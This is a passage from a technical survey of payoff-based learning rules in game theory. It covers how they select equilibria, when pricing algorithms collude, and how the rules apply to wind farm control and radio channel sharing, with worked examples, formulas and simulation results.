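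Without noise, nothing changes once every player's belief is close enough to what the others do. These consistent states are the recurrence classes, and each is an approximate Nash equilibrium if the replies are precise enough. The process can leave one only if a player explores. That player may draw a belief that makes it act in a way nobody expects. All the players' tests can then fail in the next epoch, and when everyone draws a new belief, they can reach any consistent state. A single exploration is therefore enough to reach any other class, and the exit resistance is $\min_i f_i(u_i)$. If all players use the same $f$, the process selects the approximate equilibria with the largest minimum payoff.

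Yang and Wu give the example of a stag hunt in which two players get 4 each if both hunt stag. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts stag alone gets 0. Stag is the better reply only if the other player chooses it with probability above 3/4, so uniform mistakes would select hare. With $f(u) = u$, leaving the stag equilibrium has resistance 4 and leaving the hare equilibrium has resistance 3, so the players hunt stag most of the time.

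If the players use different functions, the player who is harder to satisfy has an advantage. In another example, two players want to go out together, but the first prefers opera and the second football. Each gets 2 at their favourite event, 1 at the other's, and 0 if they go to different events. With $f(u) = u$ for both, the two meetings are equally stable. If the second player uses $f_2(u) = u - 0.1$ instead, the exit resistance falls to 0.9 at the opera but stays at 1 at the football match, so they go to football. If one player's transformed payoff is always the lowest, the process maximises that player's payoff.

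Both examples have several equilibria, but the prisoner's dilemma has only one. B is always the better reply there, so the process selects (B,B), however low its minimum payoff is.

### Repeated games and collusion

In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu extend the process to Markov games, where payoffs depend on a state that changes with the players' actions. Each player has a belief about what the others do in every state, and evaluates its policy by the discounted sum of its future payoffs. Players may observe noisy signals instead of actions, provided the signals distinguish different policies. The process again selects the approximate equilibria that maximise the smallest value of $f_i$ across players, where $f_i$ is now applied to discounted sums.

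An ordinary repeated game becomes a Markov game if the state is what the players remember, such as the last $L$ public signals. This enlarges the set of equilibria, since players can punish each other for past actions. Longer memory never lowers the minimum that the process selects, because players can ignore the oldest signal and behave as they did with a shorter memory.

Wang and Wu apply this result to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output, which they choose in whole units. In a one-shot equilibrium, each produces 4 and earns 16. If each produces 3, each earns 18, and their total of 36 is the most they can earn jointly. But a firm that raises its output to 4 while the other stays at 3 earns 20.

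The firms can sustain the higher profits by returning to an output of 4 for a few rounds whenever they detect a deviation. A deviating firm gains 2 once and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so one round is not enough to deter it, but two rounds can be. Three conditions have to hold:

- **Recall:** the firms remember at least two rounds.
- **Patience:** with two rounds of punishment, each firm values a unit of profit in the next round at more than 0.62 of a unit now, since the discount factor $d$ must satisfy $d + d^2 > 1$.
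- **Monitoring:** all firms see the same record of everyone's output, and its errors are almost always smaller than half a unit.

The theorem covers two or more firms with more general costs and demand. It assumes that some combination of outputs gives every firm a higher profit than the one-shot equilibrium does. If recall, patience and monitoring are good enough, the learning parameters can be set so that every firm earns more than the lowest one-shot equilibrium profit in every stochastically stable state. If the firms have identical costs, they can get arbitrarily close to the best profits available with equal outputs. Producing the competitive amount in every round is still an equilibrium, but firms explore more when they earn less, so the process leaves this equilibrium more easily. No firm tries to maximise joint profit, and the firms make no agreement.

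The conditions under which Wang and Wu call collusion inevitable are far from those of actual markets. The firms need a model of the market, and they have to update their beliefs in coordinated epochs and restart the game many times to collect data on its first rounds. The number of states also grows quickly with memory. If each of the two firms can choose among nine output levels, there are 6,643 possible histories with a memory of two rounds and 538,084 with three, even without errors in the signals.

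Other evidence suggests that pricing algorithms can learn to collude by less demanding methods. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two firms whose algorithms observe only market prices and their own profits. The algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36 per cent of the simulations, they learned punishments that made a one-period deviation unprofitable. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports a study of German petrol stations with one local rival each. Margins rose where both stations used pricing software, but not where only one did.

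According to the same review, most of this research concerns duopolies, and both theory and laboratory experiments indicate that collusion is harder with more firms. The Cournot example is consistent with this, since with ten firms and finely divisible output, a firm's one-off gain from deviating is about three times its loss in each round of punishment, so deterring deviation takes at least four rounds.

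Collusion also depends on the algorithm. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) surveys algorithms that provably reach an equilibrium of the one-shot game, which is the competitive outcome. It notes that the law on collusion focuses on explicit agreements, and raises the question of whether regulators should instead restrict which algorithms firms may use. Wang and Wu's result makes that question more pressing, since their firms collude because of how they explore.

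### Using a common signal

So far the players have chosen their actions independently in each round. If they all see the same random signal, such as a coin toss, they can also coordinate on a mixture of joint actions. Borowski, Marden and Shamma (2015), in *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria*, give an example in which the row player chooses T, M or B and the column player chooses L, M or R:

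| Joint action | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| (T,R) | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| (B,L) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| (M,L) | 1 | 0 |
| (T,M) | 0 | 1 |
| Any other | 0 | 0 |

The total payoff is largest, at 1.6, at (T,R) and (B,L). Neither is a Nash equilibrium, because the column player would gain by switching to M at (T,R), and the row player would at (B,L). The pure equilibria have a total of at most 1. If the players instead toss a coin and play (T,R) after heads and (B,L) after tails, each gets 0.8 on average. A player who ignored the coin and always played M would get 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, averaging 0.5, and always playing any other action would give even less.

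This makes the mixture a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint actions from which no player can gain on average by committing to one fixed action. It is efficient if no other coarse correlated equilibrium has a larger average total. The mixture is only a coarse equilibrium because a row player who sees tails and knows that the column player will play L would still prefer M. A full correlated equilibrium also rules out such deviations, and Borowski and colleagues say that a mild variant of their rule could select equilibria of this kind.

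In their rule, the signal in each round is a random number between 0 and 1. A strategy divides this interval into equal parts and assigns an action to each part. Players again have a baseline strategy and are either content or discontent, but they now judge strategies by average payoffs over long phases:

1. In the evaluation phase, everyone plays its baseline strategy and measures its average payoff.
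2. In the trial phase, a content player experiments with probability $\varepsilon^c$ by playing one fixed action throughout. A discontent player tries a random strategy.
3. In the acceptance phase, a content player keeps its trial action only if it paid clearly more than the baseline. A discontent player repeats its trial strategy and becomes content with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$, where $u$ is its average payoff in this phase.

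A content player that has not experimented becomes discontent if its average payoff in the acceptance phase is clearly below the baseline. It also becomes discontent at random with probability $\varepsilon^{2c}$.

At a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player who experiments alone finds no fixed action with a higher payoff, so it returns to its baseline and the others' payoffs recover before they react. Leaving the equilibrium therefore has resistance $2c$. At any other combination of strategies, some player can gain by playing a fixed action, so one experiment, with resistance $c$, is enough to leave. When every player is discontent, settling on a combination $s$ has resistance $n - W(s)$, where $W(s)$ is the average total payoff.

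Let $m$ be the number of content states that are coarse correlated equilibria and $k$ the number that are not. The stochastic potentials are

$$\gamma(s) = ck + 2c(m-1) + n - W(s)$$

for an equilibrium and

$$\gamma(s) = c(k-1) + 2cm + n - W(s)$$

for any other combination. The second expression has an extra $c$. Since $c$ is larger than $n$, no difference in welfare can make up for it, so equilibria come first and welfare decides among them, as under Pradelski and Young's rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, always playing B beats any mixture that includes A, so (B,B) is the only coarse correlated equilibrium and a common signal does not help. If the available strategies cannot produce any coarse correlated equilibrium, every exit has resistance $c$ and the rule selects the largest average total.

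Borowski and colleagues simulated the three-by-three game 20 times at each of four noise levels, for 100,000 iterations per run. In the second half of the runs, the players spent 9 per cent of the time at the efficient mixture at $\varepsilon = 0.15$, 16 per cent at 0.1, 84 per cent at 0.015 and 87 per cent at 0.01. The simulations used a fixed tolerance of 0.14 for comparing average payoffs, whereas the theorem requires the tolerance to equal $\varepsilon$. With two players and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, meeting that requirement would make a single phase last more than ten billion rounds.

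## Games where some players do not affect others, and noisy payoffs

The proof for the Marden–Young–Pao rule requires interdependence so that discontent can spread from any player to all the others. The group then stops searching only when every player accepts, so every player's payoff affects the outcome. A player whose payoff does not depend on the others can settle before they do, and their discontent cannot make that player discontent again.

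The learning rule still selects efficient joint actions when the players split into separate groups that do not affect each other. Suppose two pairs of players each play a prisoner's dilemma, and neither pair affects the other. The four-player game is not interdependent, but each pair forms its own Markov chain and spends most of its time at its own efficient joint action. Total welfare is the sum over the two pairs, so the joint action of all four players is also efficient most of the time. Marden and colleagues point this out, then give an example in which influence runs in only one direction and the rule fails.

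### One-way influence

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 1/4, 0 | 1/4, 3/4 |

The row player gets 1/2 from A and 1/4 from B, whatever the column player does. Welfare is 1 at (B,B) and 3/4 at (A,A), so (B,B) is efficient.

Without noise, a discontent row player keeps changing the column player's payoff until the column player is discontent too. A discontent column player has no effect on a content row player. There are therefore seven recurrence classes: the four content states, one in which both players search, and two in which only the column player searches while the row player stays at A or at B. With $c = 2$, the lowest resistances out of them are:

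| Recurrence class | Easiest way out | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four content states | one experiment | 2 |
| Row content at A, column searching | column accepts 1/4 at (A,A) | 0.75 |
| Row content at B, column searching | column accepts 3/4 at (B,B) | 0.25 |
| Both searching | row accepts 1/2 from A | 0.5 |

A tree rooted at (A,A) needs an exit from each of the other three content states and each of the three searching classes. The easiest exits form such a tree, because an experiment by the row player at (B,B) can set both players searching again. The tree's total resistance is $3 \times 2 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 7.5$.

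A tree rooted at (B,B) needs the same number of exits, but the row player has to accept 1/4 from B instead of 1/2 from A. The resistance of leaving the class where both players search therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the total rises to 7.75. The total is even higher if the row player settles at A first and moves to B later. The potentials of the remaining classes are also at least 7.75, so only the inefficient (A,A) is stochastically stable. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the players spend about 72 per cent of their time at (A,A) and 15 per cent at (B,B).

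The same calculation works for any two-player game in which the row player can always change the column player's payoff but the column player never affects the row player. Let $M(a_1)$ be the most the column player can get when the row player plays $a_1$. Then

$$\gamma(a) = K - U_1(a_1) + \big[M(a_1) - U_2(a)\big],$$

where $K$ is the same for all joint actions. The potential is smallest when the row player chooses its own favourite action and the column player makes the best of it. The column player's payoff affects only its own choice of action.

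### Why no uncoupled rule works in every game

No payoff-based rule can fix this for all finite games. Suppose the column player has only one action, and the row player again gets 1/2 from A and 1/4 from B. In one game, the column player gets 3/4 if the row player chooses B and 0 otherwise, so B is efficient. In another, the column player always gets 0, so A is efficient.

Under an uncoupled rule, the row player cannot tell the two games apart, because its own payoffs are the same in both and the column player always does the same thing. In each round, it therefore chooses A with the same probability $p$ in both games, however much memory, randomness or computing power it has. Play is efficient with probability $1-p$ in the first game and $p$ in the second. Since these add up to 1, a rule that is efficient most of the time in one game is inefficient most of the time in the other.

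If the column player had several actions and the row player could see which one it chose, the column player could use its actions to signal its payoffs. A payoff-based row player cannot see the column player's actions, so for payoff-based rules the argument also covers games where both players have a choice, like the two-by-two example.

Learning rules for narrower classes of games can still work without interdependence. *Learning Optimal Stable Matches in Decentralized Markets with Unknown Preferences* (2024) studies matching markets, where the Marden–Young–Pao theorem does not apply. Its learning rule gives each proposer three moods (content, watchful and discontent) and uses the structure of the market. In general, though, information has to pass from the affected players to those who affect them.

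### Broadcasting moods

One bit per player and round is enough. Menon and Baras (2013), in *A Distributed Learning Algorithm with Bit-valued Communications for Multi-agent Welfare Optimization*, let each player broadcast whether it is content. They write the rule for costs that the group wants to minimise. For payoffs between 0 and 1, it differs from the Marden–Young–Pao rule in how a content player reacts:

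1. Before acting, the player checks the moods it has received. If any sender was discontent, the player becomes discontent too, except with a small probability $\varepsilon^{\beta_1}$.
2. If the player is still content and its action or payoff then differs from the last round's, it stays content only with probability $\varepsilon^{\beta_2}$, whatever the new payoff is.

The positive constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ determine how strongly content players react to messages and to changes in their own payoffs. Experiments and the behaviour of discontent players stay the same.

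Menon and Baras replace the interdependence condition with a condition on two graphs. The interaction graph at a joint action has an arrow from player $j$ to player $i$ if $j$ can change $i$'s payoff by changing only its own action. The communication graph has an arrow from $j$ to $i$ if $i$ receives $j$'s messages. The condition is that, at every joint action, one can get from any player to any other by following arrows from either graph. Menon and Baras prove that the players then learn to play an efficient joint action if the noise level falls slowly to zero. Their proof also shows that the efficient joint actions are the only stochastically stable ones at a fixed noise level.

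If some players are discontent and others are content, an arrow must lead from a discontent player to a content one. If it is an interaction arrow, the discontent player eventually changes the content player's payoff. If it is a communication arrow, the content player receives the message and starts searching in the next round. Either way, discontent spreads to everyone, and the rest of the earlier proof applies.

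In the two-by-two example, the row player already affects the column player, so the only missing link is from the column player to the row player. Adding it reduces the number of recurrence classes from seven to five. The potentials become 7 for (B,B) and 7.25 for (A,A), and at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the share of time at (B,B) rises from 15 to about 82 per cent. A row player that has settled at A keeps receiving the message that the column player is discontent, so it starts searching again.

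Menon and Baras simulated a similar case with three agents, where the third agent's cost depends only on its own action. Without messages, the third agent chose the action that minimized its own cost, and the group reached a total cost of 0.6. With a single link from the first agent to the third, the group reached the minimum of 0.45.

Learning can be slow even when the connectivity condition holds. In another simulation, ten agents were arranged in a ring, and each one's cost was the average of its own action and those of its neighbours. The total cost function stayed the same as the number of neighbours varied. The agents played the best joint action 94 per cent of the time during the run when only the nearest neighbour on each side mattered, but only 44 per cent of the time when the five nearest on each side did. Menon and Baras suggest adding communication links that run opposite to the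 direction of influence, so that reactions can return by a short path.

### Wind farms

In a wind farm, that means sending messages upwind, because turbines affect only those downwind of them. Marden and colleagues present wind farms as an application of their original rule, but Menon and Baras point out that interdependence need not hold there.

A turbine's action is its axial induction factor $a$, the fraction by which it slows the wind at its rotor. A turbine on its own produces the most power at $a = 1/3$, and conventional control uses this setting everywhere. Menon and Baras (2014), in *Collaborative Extremum Seeking for Welfare Optimization*, use a simple wake model in which power is proportional to $a(1-a)^2$ times the cube of the wind speed. With their parameters, the wind speed at a turbine five rotor diameters behind another is $1 - 1.02a$ times the free wind speed. For two turbines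 in a row, with the rear one at 1/3, this gives:

| Front turbine's setting | Front power | Rear power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 100 | 28.7 | 128.7 |
| 0.216 | 89.6 | 47.4 | 137.0 |

The front turbine loses a tenth of its power, the rear one gains 65 per cent, and the total rises by 6.4 per cent. However, the formula for one-way influence implies that the rule without messages leaves the front turbine at 1/3, the setting that maximises its own power. This is the same result as conventional control, which the rule was meant to improve on.

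*A Model-Free Approach to Wind Farm Control Using Game Theoretic Methods* (Marden, Ruben and Pao, 2013) adds communication in two ways. In one design, all turbines are told the farm's total power output and use the safe experimentation rule for common payoffs. In the other, turbines exchange information only with their neighbours and use a learning rule with moods. According to Menon and Baras, the turbines use this information to compute substitute payoffs that make the game interdependent.

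The tests were simulations based on a wake model, so the results describe how fast the turbines learn in that model. Oliva Gratacos (2017), in *In-operation learning of optimal wind farm operation strategy*, summarises them:

| Design | Turbines | Rounds to reach 95% of maximum power |
|---|---|---|
| Total power sent to all | 3 | about 400 |
| Total power sent to all | 80 | about 4,000 |
| Neighbours only, with moods | 3 | up to 150,000 |

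A turbine's new setting affects the turbines behind it only when its wake reaches them, so a round cannot be much shorter than the time air takes to travel down the row. In a wind of 10 metres per second, air takes 77 seconds to pass three turbines with 77-metre rotors spaced five diameters apart. With rounds of that length, 400 rounds take about nine hours and 150,000 rounds take more than four months. The wind would have to stay the same throughout, because a change in its direction alters both the best settings and which turbines affect which others.

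Later work has mostly turned to faster methods. Oliva Gratacos reports a simulation of 60 turbines by Gebraad and van Wingerden in which safe experimentation needed up to 150 hours to find the optimum. Methods that follow the slope of the power function needed 0.6 hours, although they could stop at a local maximum and gained slightly less power. Park and Law's method, which fits a statistical model to all past settings and power readings, came close to the maximum in fewer than 50 rounds in simulations of 25 and 100 turbines. It also increased power in wind-tunnel experiments with scaled turbines. These methods rely on similar settings producing similar amounts of power, whereas the mood-based rule treats settings as unrelated options.

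Menon and Baras's 2014 method does this too. Neighbouring turbines exchange running estimates of the farm's average power, and each continuously adjusts its setting to raise that average. The theorem guarantees only that turbines starting close enough to a local optimum stay near it. Deljouyi (2020), in *Wind farm power output optimization using cooperative control methods*, keeps the game-theoretic approach but gives every turbine the same payoff.

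Ciri, Rotea and Leonardi (2017) tested model-free control in detailed simulations of turbulent flow. In one version each turbine maximised its own power, and in the other the controllers coordinated to maximise the farm's. Both versions produced more power than the baseline, so a gain over conventional settings does not by itself show that coordination helped. At the Sedini wind farm in Sardinia, engineers tested settings based on a wake model rather than a learning rule. They reduced the power of some turbines to help those downwind and measured an increase in energy, but they had too few data for firm statistical conclusions.

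### When payoffs are measured with error

Power readings fluctuate even when no turbine changes its setting. Under the Marden–Young–Pao rule, a content player keeps its baseline only if its payoff matches the baseline payoff exactly. If every reading contains a small random error, the two never match, and the player has to accept its payoff again in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a player accepts a payoff of 3/4 with probability 0.18. Both players are therefore discontent most of the time and choose almost at random.

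In the proof, leaving a content state now has resistance zero instead of $c$, so the class in which everyone is discontent is the only recurrence class. Lowering $\varepsilon$ makes the problem worse, because players accept less often but leave content states just as easily.

Rare errors disrupt learning much less. Suppose each of the two players misreads its payoff once in 10,000 rounds and otherwise reads it exactly. They then leave every joint action, good or bad, after about 5,000 rounds, and the next search takes about 74 rounds. The errors do not favour any joint action, and the players search only 1.5 per cent of the time. But they can no longer make $\varepsilon$ as small as they like, because at $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$ a search takes about 40,000 rounds and they would spend most of their time searching.

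One way to deal with frequent errors is to use a tolerance band, so that a content player ignores any payoff within a distance $\tau$ of its baseline. If the error in each observed payoff never exceeds a known bound, setting $\tau$ to twice that bound prevents the player from reacting to noise alone. However, the player may then also miss real changes in its payoff, and discontent spreads only when players notice such changes. A game can therefore be interdependent under its exact payoffs but stop being so once players ignore small changes.

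Averaging allows a narrower band. All players keep their actions fixed for a phase of $m$ rounds and compare average payoffs. If readings lie between 0 and 1 and their errors are independent, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average is off by more than $\tau/2$ by $2e^{-m\tau^2/2}$. To make such errors as rare as experiments, the phase needs

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\tau^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\varepsilon^c}$$

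rounds. The required length grows only slowly as $\varepsilon$ falls, but halving the tolerance quadruples it. With $c = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$:

| Tolerance | Rounds per phase |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 180 |
| 0.05 | about 11,600 |
| 0.01 | about 290,000 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches changes the other's payoff by at least 0.47, so a tolerance of 0.4 is narrow enough. With this tolerance, a search that took 74 rounds takes about 13,500. In a large system where each player changes anyone else's payoff by only about 0.01, a single phase takes hundreds of thousands of rounds. Gusts that last for several readings make the errors dependent, which requires even longer phases.

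Phases also require a shared clock, since otherwise a player's average mixes payoffs from before and after another player's switch. Chasparis (2017), in *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games*, adds that long phases make it harder to adapt when payoffs change. Chasparis attributes the trouble with noise to rules that act directly on how a measured payoff compares with a benchmark.

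That paper's alternative is for players to change their behaviour gradually. Each player has a probability for each action and, after every round, raises the probability of the action it just played in proportion to the payoff. With a step size of 0.01, a player who is equally likely to choose either of two actions and gets a payoff of 3/4 raises the probability of the chosen action from 0.5 to 0.50375. If the player's payoff reading is 0.2 too high, the new probability is 0.50475. Errors in both directions largely cancel over many rounds, so the players don't need phases or a tolerance band.

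However, the guarantees are weaker. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata* (2018) gives each player a payoff level to aspire to, and proves that players in certain coordination games select the equilibria that give every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium. The result does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, where the efficient joint action is not an equilibrium.

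## How small the noise must be and how long learning takes

The theorem about the Marden–Young–Pao rule holds when the noise level is small enough, but it does not give a threshold. The efficient joint action has to be more likely than all the others combined, so the noise has to fall as the number of joint actions grows. Experiments then become extremely rare, because a content player experiments with probability $\varepsilon^c$ and $c$ grows with the number of players. Two players can easily keep the noise small enough and still experiment often enough to learn in a reasonable time, but ten players usually cannot.

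### Ten players with two actions each

By the formula for comparing shares, a joint action whose welfare is $\Delta$ below the maximum gets about $\varepsilon^\Delta$ times the share of the best one. The constant in this formula is 1 if every change of action changes everyone's payoff. Suppose that there is one best joint action and that all the others tie for second place, which is the worst case. With $|A|$ joint actions in total, the best one gets more than half of the time only if

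$$(|A|-1)\,\varepsilon^{\Delta} < 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \varepsilon < (|A|-1)^{-1/\Delta}.$$

The prisoner's dilemma has four joint actions and a gap of 0.7, so any $\varepsilon$ below 0.21 is small enough. A game with ten players and two actions each has 1,024 joint actions, so $\varepsilon$ must be below about 0.001 if the gap is 1, and below about 0.000001 if the gap is 0.5.

With $c = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a content player experiments once in $10^{30}$ rounds, and the group of ten once in $10^{29}$. A computer that simulated a billion rounds per second would need more than 200 times the age of the universe to get to the first experiment. In general, if $n$ players have $k$ actions each and $c = n$, the average wait at the required noise level is about

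$$\frac{1}{n\,\varepsilon^{n}} \approx \frac{k^{\,n^2/\Delta}}{n}$$

rounds. Doubling the number of players from ten to twenty raises the exponent from 100 to 400 when the gap is 1.

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, each player experiments about once in 1,000 rounds. But a joint action with welfare one unit below the maximum still gets half as large a share as the best one, and there are 1,023 other joint actions besides the best.

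Real games are rarely as bad as the worst case, because most joint actions fall well short of second place. Suppose that chance draws every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The average welfare is then 5, and the best of the 1,024 joint actions typically has a welfare of about 7.8. For a typical game of this kind, the formula gives roughly the following shares of the time that everyone is content:

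| Noise level | Average rounds until somebody experiments | Share of the best joint action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | $10^{9}$ | 8% |
| 0.01 | $10^{19}$ | 33% |
| 0.001 | $10^{29}$ | 51% |

A designer who knew that the largest welfare was 7.8 could choose a much smaller $c$, since any value above $10 - 7.8 = 2.2$ makes the best joint action stable. With $c = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, some player experiments about once in $10^8$ rounds. But a smaller $c$ does not help discontent players settle. If ten discontent players happen to choose the best joint action, they all accept it at once with probability $\varepsilon^{2.2}$, or about one in four million.

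In *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback*, Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin tested the rule on a game of this size with randomly drawn payoffs, noise levels from 0.00001 to 0.5 and $10^{10}$ rounds of play. Even at the best noise level, the players spent a negligible share of their time at the efficient joint action, and their average welfare was about 11 per cent below the maximum. Random play would fall about 36 per cent short in a typical game with uniform payoffs, so the rule did steer the players away from bad outcomes.

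The table suggests why they did not find the best one. If $c$ is 10, a group of content players experiments about ten times in $10^{10}$ rounds at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and almost certainly never at 0.01. At much higher noise, they experiment often but hardly favour the best joint action. The test covers only one game, and the paper doesn't give the value of $c$ or the players' starting moods, which both matter at low noise.

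### Lowering the noise over time

A designer can start with a high noise level and reduce it gradually, as in simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts fewer and fewer worsening moves as it runs. Menon and Baras apply this idea to the Marden–Young–Pao rule. All players use the same noise level $\varepsilon_t$ in round $t$, and it falls steadily to zero. If the game is interdependent and

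$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \varepsilon_t^{\,c} = \infty,$$

then the probability that the players choose an efficient joint action in round $t$ approaches 1 as $t$ grows.

The condition keeps the noise from falling too fast. Suppose two players with $c = 2$ use $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, which makes the sum finite. If they are content at an inefficient joint action in round 100, the chance that either will ever experiment again is about 2 per cent. The schedule $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/c}$ falls slowly enough, because each content player then experiments with probability $1/t$, and these probabilities add up to infinity.

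To prove the theorem, Menon and Baras first show that the starting state's influence on the process disappears over time. A group in any state needs at most one experiment to reach the class in which everyone is discontent. Two groups that follow the rule from different starting states therefore have a chance of order $\varepsilon_t^c$ of reaching the same state within a fixed number of rounds, after which their futures have the same probabilities. Since these chances add up to infinity, the influence of the starting state disappears. The stationary distributions at successive noise levels also converge to the limit in Young's theorem, and the distribution of the process's state converges to the same limit.

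This is convergence in probability, which does not require play to settle permanently. With $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/c}$, the players keep experimenting forever, though less and less often, and some of these experiments take them away from the efficient joint action for a while. The paper claims convergence with probability one in its introduction, but its theorem establishes only the weaker convergence in probability.

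Menon and Baras illustrate the method with the prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1/2. Welfare settled near its maximum with $\varepsilon$ fixed at 0.001 or 0.0001 but not at 0.01, though the players took longer to learn at the two smaller values. With $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, they searched a lot early on and later stayed mostly at mutual cooperation. This schedule satisfies the theorem's condition only if $c$ is at most 2. Menon and Baras state the rule with $c$ above 2, but $c = 2$ is also large enough when there are two players.

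If the noise level falls over time, the designer does not have to choose a single value, but this does not make learning fast. With ten players, $c = 10$ and $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/10}$, the noise reaches 0.1 after $10^{10}$ rounds and 0.01 after $10^{20}$. Menon and Baras leave the rate of convergence as an open question.

### Sharing radio channels

*Game of Thrones* (Bistritz and Leshem, 2018) proves a finite-time result for a narrower class of games. Each of $n$ players chooses one of at least $n$ radio channels. A channel's average quality can differ between players, and the reward fluctuates from round to round. Players who choose the same channel collide and get nothing. The aim is to find the channel assignment with the largest total average reward, although each player sees only its own actions and rewards.

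The original Marden–Young–Pao rule does not work here, for two reasons. A content player would react to every fluctuation in its reward. The game is also not interdependent, because two players who collide get nothing, regardless of what players on other channels do.

Bistritz and Leshem divide time into epochs, numbered $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, with three phases in each:

1. **Exploration**, for $L_1 k^s$ rounds. The players choose channels at random, and each averages its rewards on every channel, leaving out collisions.
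2. **Game of Thrones**, for $L_2 k^s$ rounds. The players treat these averages as fixed payoffs and follow a modified mood rule. Each counts how often it was content on each channel.
3. **Exploitation**, for $L_3 2^k$ rounds. Each player stays on the channel with the highest count over roughly the latest half of all Game of Thrones phases.

The designer can choose any positive lengths $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ and any positive exponent $s$. Using averages as payoffs in the second phase prevents the fluctuations from affecting the mood rule.

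Players choose their channels as under the original rule, but their moods change differently. A content player that stays on its channel without a collision remains content. A player that collides always becomes discontent. In every other case, a player with payoff $u$ becomes content with probability

$$\frac{u}{u_{\max}}\,\varepsilon^{\,u_{\max}-u},$$

where $u_{\max}$ is its payoff on its own best channel.

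Discontent can now spread without interdependence. A discontent player eventually chooses a content player's channel, and the collision leaves both discontent. Only players already in a collision cannot be influenced by others, and they are already discontent.

When all players settle on an assignment $a$, their exponents add up to $\sum_i u_{i,\max} - W(a)$, so the best assignment is again the easiest to reach. The proof requires $c$ to exceed only the smallest value of this sum, instead of the number of players. One of the simulations uses these average rewards:

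| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| **Player 2** | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| **Player 3** | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

All three players like channel 3 best. In the best assignment, player 1 gets channel 3, player 2 gets channel 2 and player 3 gets channel 1, for a total of 1.55. The players' individual maxima add up to 2, which is 0.45 more, so any $c$ above 0.45 is large enough. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, lowering $c$ from 3 to 1 raises a content player's chance of experimenting from one in a million to one in a hundred.

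The best assignment must also take up more than half of the second phase. The players cannot see the joint action, so each must work out its channel from its own counts. Suppose two players spend 40 per cent of the time at the best assignment, with player 1 on channel 1 and player 2 on channel 2. They spend another 30 per cent with player 1 on channel 2 and player 2 on channel 1, and the last 30 per cent with player 1 on channel 2 and player 2 on channel 3. Channel 2 is then the most frequent choice of both players, so they would collide throughout the exploitation phase. If the best assignment takes up more than half of the time, each player uses its assigned channel more than half of the time, so its highest count is for the right channel.

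The proof gives an explicit noise level that guarantees this majority. In the three-player example, that level is below $10^{-9}$. The simulations worked with larger noise levels, and the results hardly changed as $\varepsilon$ varied over four orders of magnitude. With $L_1 = 500$, $L_2 = L_3 = 6{,}000$ and phases of constant length before exploitation, the players used the best assignment in every exploitation phase after the second epoch, which ends after 49,000 rounds. In another test, five players with randomly drawn rewards quickly got more than 90 per cent of the largest possible total.

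Bistritz and Leshem measure performance by regret, the total reward the group loses over $T$ rounds compared with using the best assignment throughout. Exploitation phases double in length, so $T$ rounds contain only about $\log_2 T$ epochs. The first two phases of epoch $k$ add at most an amount proportional to $k^s$ to the regret, and mistakes in the third become rare fast enough to add little. The expected regret is therefore at most of order $(\log T)^{1+s}$. No method can achieve regret of lower order than $\log T$, because even a single player choosing among channels of unknown quality has to lose that much.

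The bound applies only once $T$ is large enough, which can take an extremely long time when there are many players. The second phase has to be long compared with the mixing time, the number of rounds a chain needs to get close to its stationary distribution. Suppose $s = 1$ and $L_2$ is a hundred times too short. The second phase then becomes long enough in about the hundredth epoch, when a single exploitation phase lasts $2^{100} L_3$ rounds. Bistritz and Leshem acknowledge that their method may be slow with many players.

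### One bit from each player

Waiting for experiments is unnecessary if the players can tell each other when they are satisfied. *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* keeps the acceptance probabilities of the Marden–Young–Pao rule but drops moods and baselines. For the first $K$ rounds, the players do the following:

1. Each player chooses an action at random, with equal probabilities.
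2. A player that receives $u$ sends the bit 1 to everyone with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$, and otherwise sends 0. It always sends 0 if $u$ is not above its own minimum acceptable payoff.
3. If every player sent 1, each adds one to its count for the action it just played.

After that, each player repeats the action with its highest count for the rest of the game.

The players all send 1 at an acceptable joint action $a$ with probability $\varepsilon^{n-W(a)}$, the same product as before. Because they try all joint actions equally often, each acceptable joint action's share of the rounds in which they all send 1 is exactly proportional to $\varepsilon^{-W(a)}$. The rounds are independent, so the starting point has no effect and there is no constant $c$. Like mood messages, these messages also make interdependence unnecessary.

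Here too, the best joint action needs a majority, this time among the endorsed rounds. Let $M$ be the number of joint actions that all players find acceptable, $\Delta$ the welfare gap between the best and second-best of these, and $\delta$ any positive number. The noise has to satisfy

$$\varepsilon < (M+\delta)^{-1/\Delta}.$$

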